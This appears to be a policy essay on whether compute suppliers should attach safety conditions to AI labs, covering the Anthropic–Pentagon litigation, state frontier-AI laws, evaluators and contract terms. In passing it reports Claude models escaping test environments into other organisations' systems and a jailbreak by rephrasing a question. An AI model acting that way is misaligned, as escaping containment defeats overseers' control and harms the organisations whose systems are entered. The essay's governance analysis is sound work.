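A serious argument supports his reluctance. A lab knows its own models better than its chip supplier does, employs full-time safety staff, and answers to its own directors, customers and regulators. Even a supplier with the technical skill to judge would be replacing the lab's decision with an outsider's. It is also hard to say where the supplier's supervision would stop, because chips are general-purpose. Germany's promise to Switzerland about 35 mm ammunition restricted only a handful of decisions, but nearly everything a lab does runs on its chips, so a supplier that makes chips conditional on good conduct could end up supervising the whole business. It would also have to explain why it doesn't supervise the drug companies and weather services that buy the same hardware.

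### Whose good the condition serves

People usually call this complaint paternalism, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force a person to do something only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defined paternalism as interference with someone's liberty for reasons that refer exclusively to that person's own welfare, interests or values. Under his later three-part definition, one person acts paternalistically toward another by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that this will make them better off.

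A typical safety condition fails the last part. For example, a supplier that requires a lab to test whether its models can help make biological weapons is protecting the people such weapons could kill, most of whom have no dealings with the lab. The other two parts are arguable. A lab that signs the contract has consented, although consent means less when compute is scarce and the lab has no other supplier.

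Dworkin also described a mixed case, which he called impure paternalism. For example, a ban on making cigarettes restricts the manufacturer to protect smokers, who could protect themselves by not smoking. He did not count a ban on pollution as paternalism, because a factory's neighbours cannot choose to avoid the fumes. On this view, a supplier would be acting paternalistically towards users if it forbade a lab to offer companion chatbots to willing adults, but not if it required safeguards against AI-run attacks on hospitals.

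A supplier can check a proposed term by asking whether it would still want the term if all losses fell on the lab and its willing customers. If so, the term is paternalistic or commercial, like a requirement that the lab keep more cash in reserve. Some terms benefit both the lab and outsiders. Better security against model theft, for example, protects the lab's trade secrets and keeps dangerous capabilities from thieves. Such a term is defensible if the danger to outsiders would justify it even without the benefit to the lab.

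Mill discussed a seller similar to the chip supplier, the seller of poisons, which can be used innocently or for murder. He accepted that the law might make the seller record the buyer's name and address and the quantity sold, and ask what the poison was for. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. The register he accepted looks much like a know-your-customer rule with an end-use undertaking. His reasoning supports making labs disclose and record what they do rather than seek permission for each project. However, Mill was discussing rules made by the state, and he did not propose that druggists write their own.

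Some labs warn that their technology could harm outsiders. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. But a lab that has published such a warning can't credibly tell a supplier that its safety practices concern nobody else.

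### Private power without accountability

Huang and Amodei disagree about the size of the danger, and somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Even if a condition protects third parties, that doesn't mean Nvidia should make that decision. This version of the objection is much harder to answer. A few companies would be writing rules for an industry that affects everyone. Nobody elected them, they wouldn't have to give reasons, and a lab that thought they had made a mistake would have nowhere to appeal.

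The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A lab would be in that position if its supplier could reclaim its compute whenever the supplier judged the lab harmful, as Elon Musk said SpaceX could. It would have an incentive to please the supplier on matters unrelated to safety, such as what the lab's executives say in public.

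Suppliers can reply that they already have this power. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides who gets them first, and it exercises power over the industry whether it allocates them by price, length of relationship or safety record. Declining to set safety terms would not remove that power. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks suppliers are neutral now, but it doesn't entitle suppliers to use the power however they like.

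A supplier that sets safety terms needs more justification when labs have few alternatives. If a lab can easily buy elsewhere, one supplier's terms are ordinary commerce. If it cannot, the terms work more like regulation. Scarcity also gives a supplier its leverage, so the supplier best able to change a lab's behaviour needs the strongest justification.

### The case for a duty to act

A supplier that sets no safety terms also needs to justify that choice. The *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international text on companies' responsibilities to people harmed by their business partners. They are not legally binding, but many large companies have adopted policies based on them.

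Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms through its own activities. It should also try to prevent or reduce harms directly linked to its operations, products or services through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them. The official commentary counts entities in a company's value chain among those relationships, so selling through a neocloud would not by itself relieve Nvidia of this responsibility.

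Under Principle 19, what a company should do about a harm depends on how the company is involved and on its leverage, which the commentary defines as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company with leverage should use it. A company without enough should try to gain more, for instance by offering incentives or working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself harm people. The right response also depends on how severe the harm is and whether the relationship is crucial to the company. Huang's plan to talk before cutting anyone off follows the same order, but under the principles, a supplier with leverage should start that conversation without waiting for a hypothetical situation to arise.

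The drafters had in mind harms such as forced labour in a factory or villagers driven off their land, so applying their principles to catastrophic AI risk is an extension. But a disaster that killed millions would violate the right to life on any reading, and the principles cover potential harms as well as actual ones. Under the principles, a company that has to choose should deal first with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. A catastrophe ranks high on both counts. Compensation would mean little afterwards, and according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one.

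A supplier responding to forced labour can appeal to standards that almost every government has accepted. But no comparable standard defines a careless frontier lab, and experts disagree about how likely the harm is. The principles therefore support a duty to question labs and press them to reduce serious risks, but they give much less support to a supplier cutting off labs that don't meet its own definition of safety. The instruction to weigh the effects of leaving also matters, because the compute a supplier takes from one lab may go to a less careful one.

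### When the supplier is also a rival or an investor

A supplier's own interests can bias its judgement for or against a lab. Jing, a lawyer who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, discusses Nvidia in the journal ProMarket. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and also owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and the neocloud CoreWeave, so it could gain by favouring them over their competitors when chips are short. Jing found no public evidence that it has done so. She argues that its duty to shareholders would require such favouritism, which seems too strong, because directors have wide discretion and Nvidia also earns a great deal from labs in which it has no stake. Still, a safety condition would give a supplier with such investments a respectable reason to refuse orders from competitors of the companies it has invested in.

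Jing's other example is SpaceX, which is both a supplier and a rival to Anthropic. A compute provider can learn when a customer trains its models, how heavily it uses the chips and what it is researching. A safety condition could reveal even more, since a supplier checking compliance would ask for test results and development plans that would be useful to a competitor. Jing also warns that a supplier that earns enough from a rival may stop competing hard against it. Such a supplier might also overlook a breach of the safety terms.

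In June 2026, a supplier with a conflict of interest made something close to an enforcement decision. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, and it sells competing models. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises media reports that Amazon's researchers got Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline.

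Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, and some reports said it went to Anthropic first. Analysts Roytburg interviewed noted that Amazon is also behind in building the best models and would suffer little if the leading developer had a setback. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model built to write secure code.

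Outsiders can't tell which motive prevailed, and perhaps Amazon's managers couldn't either. A rival with deep access may be the first to notice a real danger, so the conflict of interest wasn't a reason for Amazon to keep quiet. But a supplier with such a conflict shouldn't also decide whether the finding is serious enough to cut the lab off. It could report the finding to an independent evaluator and let the evaluator judge.

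### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon

Anthropic has itself been the supplier in such a dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company's policy for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (AI selecting and striking targets without a human decision). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

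On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes.

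Hegseth's announcement went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Taken literally, it would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the US military, choose between that work and supplying Anthropic with compute. The government was trying to use suppliers' leverage over a lab for a purpose unrelated to making the lab more careful. Judge Rita Lin later blocked the order. Any company that sets up a procedure for cutting off a lab should expect a government to ask to use it.

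#### The arguments

The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress and the President set the limits on what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, an official who worked on the negotiations, complained that the company had asked for an approval role. He was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the company's limits.

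The second argument was about reliability. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that media reports Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Thayer (2026), who supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders can't be certain what will work if a vendor of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

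Anthropic replied that it knew its product's limits and considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to handle. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had no objection to the operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. One article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that a government unhappy with a vendor's terms can simply stop buying and needs no extraordinary powers. Another granted that Claude did raise some reliability concerns from the government's point of view.

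One of Anthropic's two limits is easier to defend than the other. A manufacturer is well placed to warn that its product is not ready for a dangerous use, and the warning protects both soldiers and civilians. But whether surveillance law has fallen behind technology is a political question on which a company has no special standing, though it may still decline to take part. The Pentagon's argument about democratic authority is strong on that question. It justifies buying from someone else, but it doesn't obviously justify a penalty that affects the vendor's other customers.

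#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in one of the two statutes, which requires the risk to come from an "adversary". Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and has no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close".

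A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second statute, by two votes to one. That statute's definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. He found that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Lin had noted that one of these stoppages, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

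In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares her worry that the majority's reading treats a supplier's open enforcement of its contract as a security risk.

Only the designation under the second statute remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive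 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court held that a supplier may not set such terms. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that insists on its terms. The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning is still a concern for compute suppliers. Anthropic could not turn off a deployed model, but a cloud supplier can turn off the capacity it rents out. If the Pentagon depended on a lab's models running on that capacity, a clause allowing suspension on safety grounds might count as a risk that the supplier would deny the models' function, whatever its motive. No court has decided this, and a supplier could reduce the risk by exempting government workloads from suspension.

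A lab also has a weaker claim to be left alone than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon could point to elected officials and laws governing its conduct. A private lab has no democratic mandate, so a supplier that sets terms for it is one unaccountable company constraining another. This makes the private-power objection less serious, though the public has no more say in the supplier's rules than in the lab's.

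### Terms that would be easier to defend

A supplier that publishes its terms before anyone signs gives up some of the arbitrary power that Pettit described. Labs can plan around a known rule, and outsiders can criticise it. Musk's statement about reclaiming compute, by contrast, came in a post after the deal and did not define harm. Publication also makes it harder for a supplier that wants its chips back to invent a breach, because others can see whether the rule it is enforcing is old or new. It won't prevent every dispute, since the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two limits before it objected to them.

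The terms should also be the same for every customer in the same position, including the supplier's own AI division and any lab it has invested in. Google would have to hold Google DeepMind to the condition it set for Anthropic, and SpaceX would have to hold Grok's developers to it. This is a simple test of sincerity, because a supplier that finds a requirement too burdensome for its own lab probably doesn't think it essential to safety. The supplier can still ask more of a frontier lab than of a ten-person start-up by setting a threshold, such as a level of model capability or an amount of compute, and applying the same terms to every customer above it.

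Finally, the lab needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the supplier. The commentary on Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles similarly says that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, so any necessary ruling should come from an independent third party. The phone call that Anthropic reportedly offered the Pentagon failed this test because Anthropic, as the supplier, would have decided each exception itself, possibly in the middle of an operation.

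The two courts disagreed about whether the government had to give a supplier a hearing before excluding it. The D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing after the exclusion because the Pentagon had claimed urgency, while Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a prior hearing. A chip or cloud supplier could draw on both rulings by giving a lab written reasons and a hearing before suspending service, unless waiting would be dangerous. In that case, it could suspend service immediately, provided that an independent body reviewed the decision within days and could order service restored.

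## Choosing what to require and who judges it

A chip or cloud company may not know what counts as safe frontier development. Its engineers understand power, networking and hardware faults, while a safety condition may depend on whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A supplier that judges badly could cut off a careful lab or keep supplying a careless one whose paperwork is in order. Hiring a few specialists wouldn't solve this, because specialists disagree about how safe is safe enough.

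This objection applies to some suppliers much more than others, since several also build models and have published frontier safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. The table shows the other six elements for five compute suppliers.

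| Element | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI (SpaceX) | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Security for model weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Conditions for halting development | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
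| Timetable for evaluations | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Google and Microsoft can hardly plead ignorance. Nvidia, whose chips reach the most labs, has the thinnest framework of the five, and the better-known neoclouds are not on METR's list at all. (A framework only shows that a company has thought about the problem, not that it would judge another lab well.)

A supplier that lacks expertise can choose a requirement whose breach is obvious, or it can let someone better qualified judge compliance. Exporters of nuclear reactors have tried the first approach.

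### How reactor vendors judged their customers

In September 2011, the main exporters of nuclear power plants published Principles of Conduct after about three years of talks convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Each vendor said that before contracting to supply a plant, it would expect to have made a reasonable judgement about the customer's country. The principles covered safety, physical security, spent fuel, compensation for accidents and the risk that civilian technology would end up in a weapons programme. They are the closest precedent for a safety condition on compute, because competing sellers agreed on what to consider about a customer before a sale.

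Knowing how to build a safe reactor doesn't qualify a vendor to judge whether a government can regulate one for sixty years. The principles reduced this problem by including facts a vendor could look up, such as whether the country had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, or belonged to one of the treaties on nuclear liability. Each vendor still decided for itself on questions that were harder to verify, such as whether the regulator was competent. The principles were voluntary, and no outside body could overrule a vendor's decision.

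The principles' effect is hard to establish. Vendors rarely publicise the sales they decline, and there seems to be no well-known case of a sale that failed because of the principles. GE and Westinghouse did hold back from building reactors in India for years, but mainly because a 2010 Indian law, which predates the principles, exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. This is better evidence that sellers respond to liability than that they respond to a code of conduct.

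A compute supplier has fewer facts to check because there is no convention on frontier AI safety that a lab's home country could have joined. The closest substitutes are three US state laws.

### Compliance with existing safety law

The least demanding condition is that the lab obey the safety laws that already apply to it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the heaviest Illinois duties start a year later.

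All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and the other two states give them 72 hours, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

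A contract could borrow the definition of catastrophic risk from the California and Illinois laws. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition is far more precise than Musk's phrase about actions that harm humanity. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that it also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion would help a supplier that wants to stay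 out of disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Summaries of New York's law contradict each other. Levi and colleagues put its casualty threshold at 100 people, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical. New York amended its act after passing it, so a drafter should copy from the amended text.

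Missing documents are the easiest breaches to spot. Anyone can check whether a lab has a framework on its website, or whether it published a transparency report when it released a new model. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety, who must check whether the lab has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls, and explain each deviation. The lab then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. A supplier could make the published audit report a condition of supply without judging the lab's compliance itself. It could also rely on a public list of compliant developers, which the state agency is allowed but not required to publish, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

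Violations that don't show up as a missing document are harder to write a clause around. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so a clause that depends on an official finding may never be triggered. A clause that lets the supplier decide whether the lab broke the law raises the competence problem again. Missing documents and deviations reported by the auditor are safer triggers.

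Even this modest condition would add to what the laws do. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic earned $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, while losing compute would cost it billions. A contract can also bind labs below the revenue threshold or outside these states. If it copies the legal text instead of referring to whatever law is in force, the duty remains even if the law is repealed, which matters because the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers.

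A good deal of risk remains. Under the California and New York laws, the evidence comes mostly from the developer's own documents (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A lab can comply by honestly describing a weak approach and sticking to it. A model that reaches dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the laws' definition of a frontier model, so a contract would do better to cover the lab's most capable models regardless of training compute.

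### Publishing and following a framework

For the biggest labs, the next requirement overlaps with the law, because SB 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A supplier's contract, though, can set minimum contents for the framework. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, six had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Most leading labs would therefore have to change little to meet a clause requiring all nine, but xAI would have to add three.

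A lab would breach this condition by skipping a test its framework promised, or by releasing a model without the promised safeguards. Deciding whether that has happened takes some judgement, because much of the frameworks' wording is loose. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds to keep flexibility. xAI relies on numerical benchmarks. An outsider can check these more easily, but a lab can choose a benchmark its models will do well on.

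The lab also writes the standard and can rewrite it. When METR compared labs' frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic's had conditions for halting development. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Illinois will require a lab to publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A supplier should ask for notice before a change takes effect and name in the contract the version it relied on, so that the lab can't cure a breach by editing the document.

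Labs have an uneven record of keeping safety promises when there is no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses (external red-teaming), and gave a point for each indicator that the company's own public documents showed it had met.

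The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which joined a year late, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. A company may have done more than it disclosed, and it might have done the same things without promising anything. The result is still useful for drafting a contract, because it shows that outsiders relying on public documents can't confirm about half of what companies promised. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that specify what evidence would show compliance, suit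 the company's place in the supply chain, and can be verified by the public. A safety condition could meet all three recommendations and also attach a consequence for noncompliance.

### Protecting the weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Eleven of METR's twelve frameworks include a commitment to protect weights. In the White House study, weight security scored by far the lowest of the commitments, averaging 17 percent, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The scores are low partly because companies have good reason not to publicise their defences, and Wang and colleagues also question whether the commitment suited companies that mostly don't develop models.

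A contract can avoid the secrecy problem by having the lab show its defences to a security assessor in confidence. It also needs to state the level of protection the lab must meet. RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels in 2024, ranging from security that stops amateurs to security that could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders. A lab would breach the condition if it failed an assessment at the agreed level and did not fix the faults in time. A theft shouldn't automatically count as a breach, since a stronger attacker may succeed even against a lab that meets the agreed level.

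The competence objection is weakest here, at least for cloud suppliers, because they already keep intruders out of data centres. But the lab's weights sit on the supplier's machines, so a theft may be the supplier's fault. The contract has to specify which company secures what, and the assessor should examine both companies. A chip supplier doesn't secure the building where its chips run, so it would depend entirely on the assessor's report.

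Good security doesn't restrict what a lab builds or stop a model from causing harm while the lab is running it. In the four Anthropic incidents that Mascellino (2026) mentions in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without anyone stealing weights. If a lab publishes its weights, a security condition can only apply before release.

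### Testing by an independent evaluator

A lab that accepts this requirement lets an outside body test its models before release, and perhaps during training. The laws don't go this far. A lab's framework under the Illinois act must address the use of third-party evaluators, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and its transparency report must state how far those evaluators were involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A lab could presumably report that they had little involvement. The Illinois audit also differs from a model evaluation, because the auditor checks whether the lab followed the act and the lab's own framework, while an evaluator tries to find out what the model can do.

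The supplier needs very little judgement to decide whether a lab has refused access, released the model before the tests finished, or withheld the results. A clause against refusing to cooperate covers many breaches, as it does in American arms checks. But a lab could admit an evaluator for two days, offer only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and claim to have complied. Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit the company to tests that draw out a model's full abilities, so the contract should specify in detail how long the evaluator gets, which version of the model it tests and what tools it may use.

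A lab could still release a model after an evaluator reports a danger. The supplier could require the lab to publish the evaluator's finding and its own reply. Treating an adverse finding as a breach would go much further, because the evaluator could then veto the release.

### Halting at a stated capability

The most demanding condition requires a lab to stop training or releasing a model that reaches a stated capability until the lab has adequate safeguards. Someone has to judge whether the model has the capability and whether the safeguards are adequate, and a supplier is badly placed to judge either.

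Labs also define similar dangers differently. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, one of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The same model might therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. A supplier that wrote a fourth definition would be setting industry policy on the question it knows least about.

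A supplier could instead hold each lab to the lab's own threshold. If an evaluator finds that a model has reached it, the lab must apply the safeguards its framework promised or stop. The supplier then needs no theory of AI safety, but this approach favours labs that promise little. Four of the twelve frameworks, including Amazon's and xAI's, had no conditions for halting development. Amazon and SpaceX would each have to change their own framework before they could impose a halting condition on Anthropic and claim to treat their own developers the same way.

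Stopping a release is easier to enforce than stopping training, because a release is public. But a lab can still use an unreleased model internally, where it may do harm or speed up work on the next model. A lab may also avoid testing for a capability that would oblige it to stop, so the condition would achieve little without a testing timetable. Even if the lab does stop, its competitors will continue. A halt would also hurt the lab so much that few suppliers acting alone could get it to promise one.

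### The September 2026 pledge

Six companies have recently promised several of these things in public. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and that keep it from hacking other systems
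- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The text has fewer than 400 words and no mechanism for holding a company liable, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

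Deadlines were added later. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

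Three of the signatories sell or rent out compute, but none signed as a supplier. The four layers cover a company's own models and don't address its customers. The accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, suggests that suppliers need not answer for the labs they supply. Huang helped shape the text and gather support for it, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), so Nvidia could have proposed something about customers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting, but neither company signed.

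Nvidia's position was similar when it joined the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The document recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. But where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Nvidia's promises therefore covered its own models but not the much larger number that other companies train on its chips.

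The accord could still be useful to a supplier. A contract could require the lab to do what it has already promised the President, by the dates it has accepted, and a signatory would find it awkward to refuse. After the signing, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. If the company rents its compute, the supplier could. Whoever drafts the contract would have to add a date for the auditor's report and choose between an auditor and an evaluator, since the accord accepts either. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and discussing a refusal to supply at those meetings would raise competition law problems.

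### Who pays, appoints and dismisses the evaluator

Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That description would fit even better if SpaceX judged a safety condition, because it would be assessing Anthropic's work while building a rival model. Having an independent evaluator judge instead largely removes this conflict of interest, and it answers the competence objection better than anything a supplier could do in-house.

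Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026) reports that Nadella indicated support in September 2026 for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested them. Microsoft supplies both their companies, so Nadella could ask for evaluators in the next contract, but his reported remarks were about the practice in general, not Microsoft's terms of supply.

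If the lab chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Illinois and the accord both have the audited company hire the auditor. Illinois tries to reduce the risk of leniency with rules on competence, conflicts of interest and publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these rules as detailed, and a contract could include the same ones.

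An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such rules may not be enough. Factories there used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors were far less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories went on to pollute less. Rechecking would work less well for AI, because a model's ability to help a terrorist is harder to measure than smoke, but the changes to who chose and paid the auditor would carry over.

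A supplier could fund evaluations in a similar way by adding a small charge to every frontier lab's compute bill and paying it into a separate fund. A 0.1 percent charge on Anthropic's October agreements with SpaceX would raise about $3.1 million a month. The lab would still bear the cost, but it couldn't threaten to stop paying a particular evaluator.

Choosing the evaluator is harder, because a supplier that competes with the lab shouldn't make that choice. The two companies could agree on a list of qualified evaluators when they sign the contract, and the fund could assign one at random for a fixed term. Evaluators should have no financial stake in the lab, the supplier or their competitors, and shouldn't sell consulting to any of them. The list may be short, since few organisations can test frontier models well and many of their staff come from the labs.

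Neither the lab nor the supplier should be able to dismiss an evaluator on its own. The lab would be tempted to do so after a bad report, and a supplier that wanted its chips back might do so after a good one. The independent body that hears the lab's appeals could remove an evaluator for incompetence, a conflict of interest or a leak. The evaluator should send its full findings to the lab but only its conclusion to the supplier, which doesn't need a rival's test results to know whether the lab has met the condition.

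Suppliers can't leave every decision to an evaluator. An evaluator can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, whether its security meets the agreed level, or whether a model has crossed the lab's own threshold. But if the contract requires only that the lab be "safe", the evaluator has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it has no more right than Nvidia to make that decision for everyone else.

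## Writing the clause: triggers, remedies and resale

An evaluator's finding affects a lab's supply only if the contract provides for it. The drafter has to turn a requirement such as "admit an independent evaluator" into terms that a judge could apply without knowing much about AI. Those terms cover the lab's promise, what counts as a breach, notice, the time allowed to cure (fix) a breach, who settles disputes, the remedy, and how supply resumes.

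### The promise and the breach

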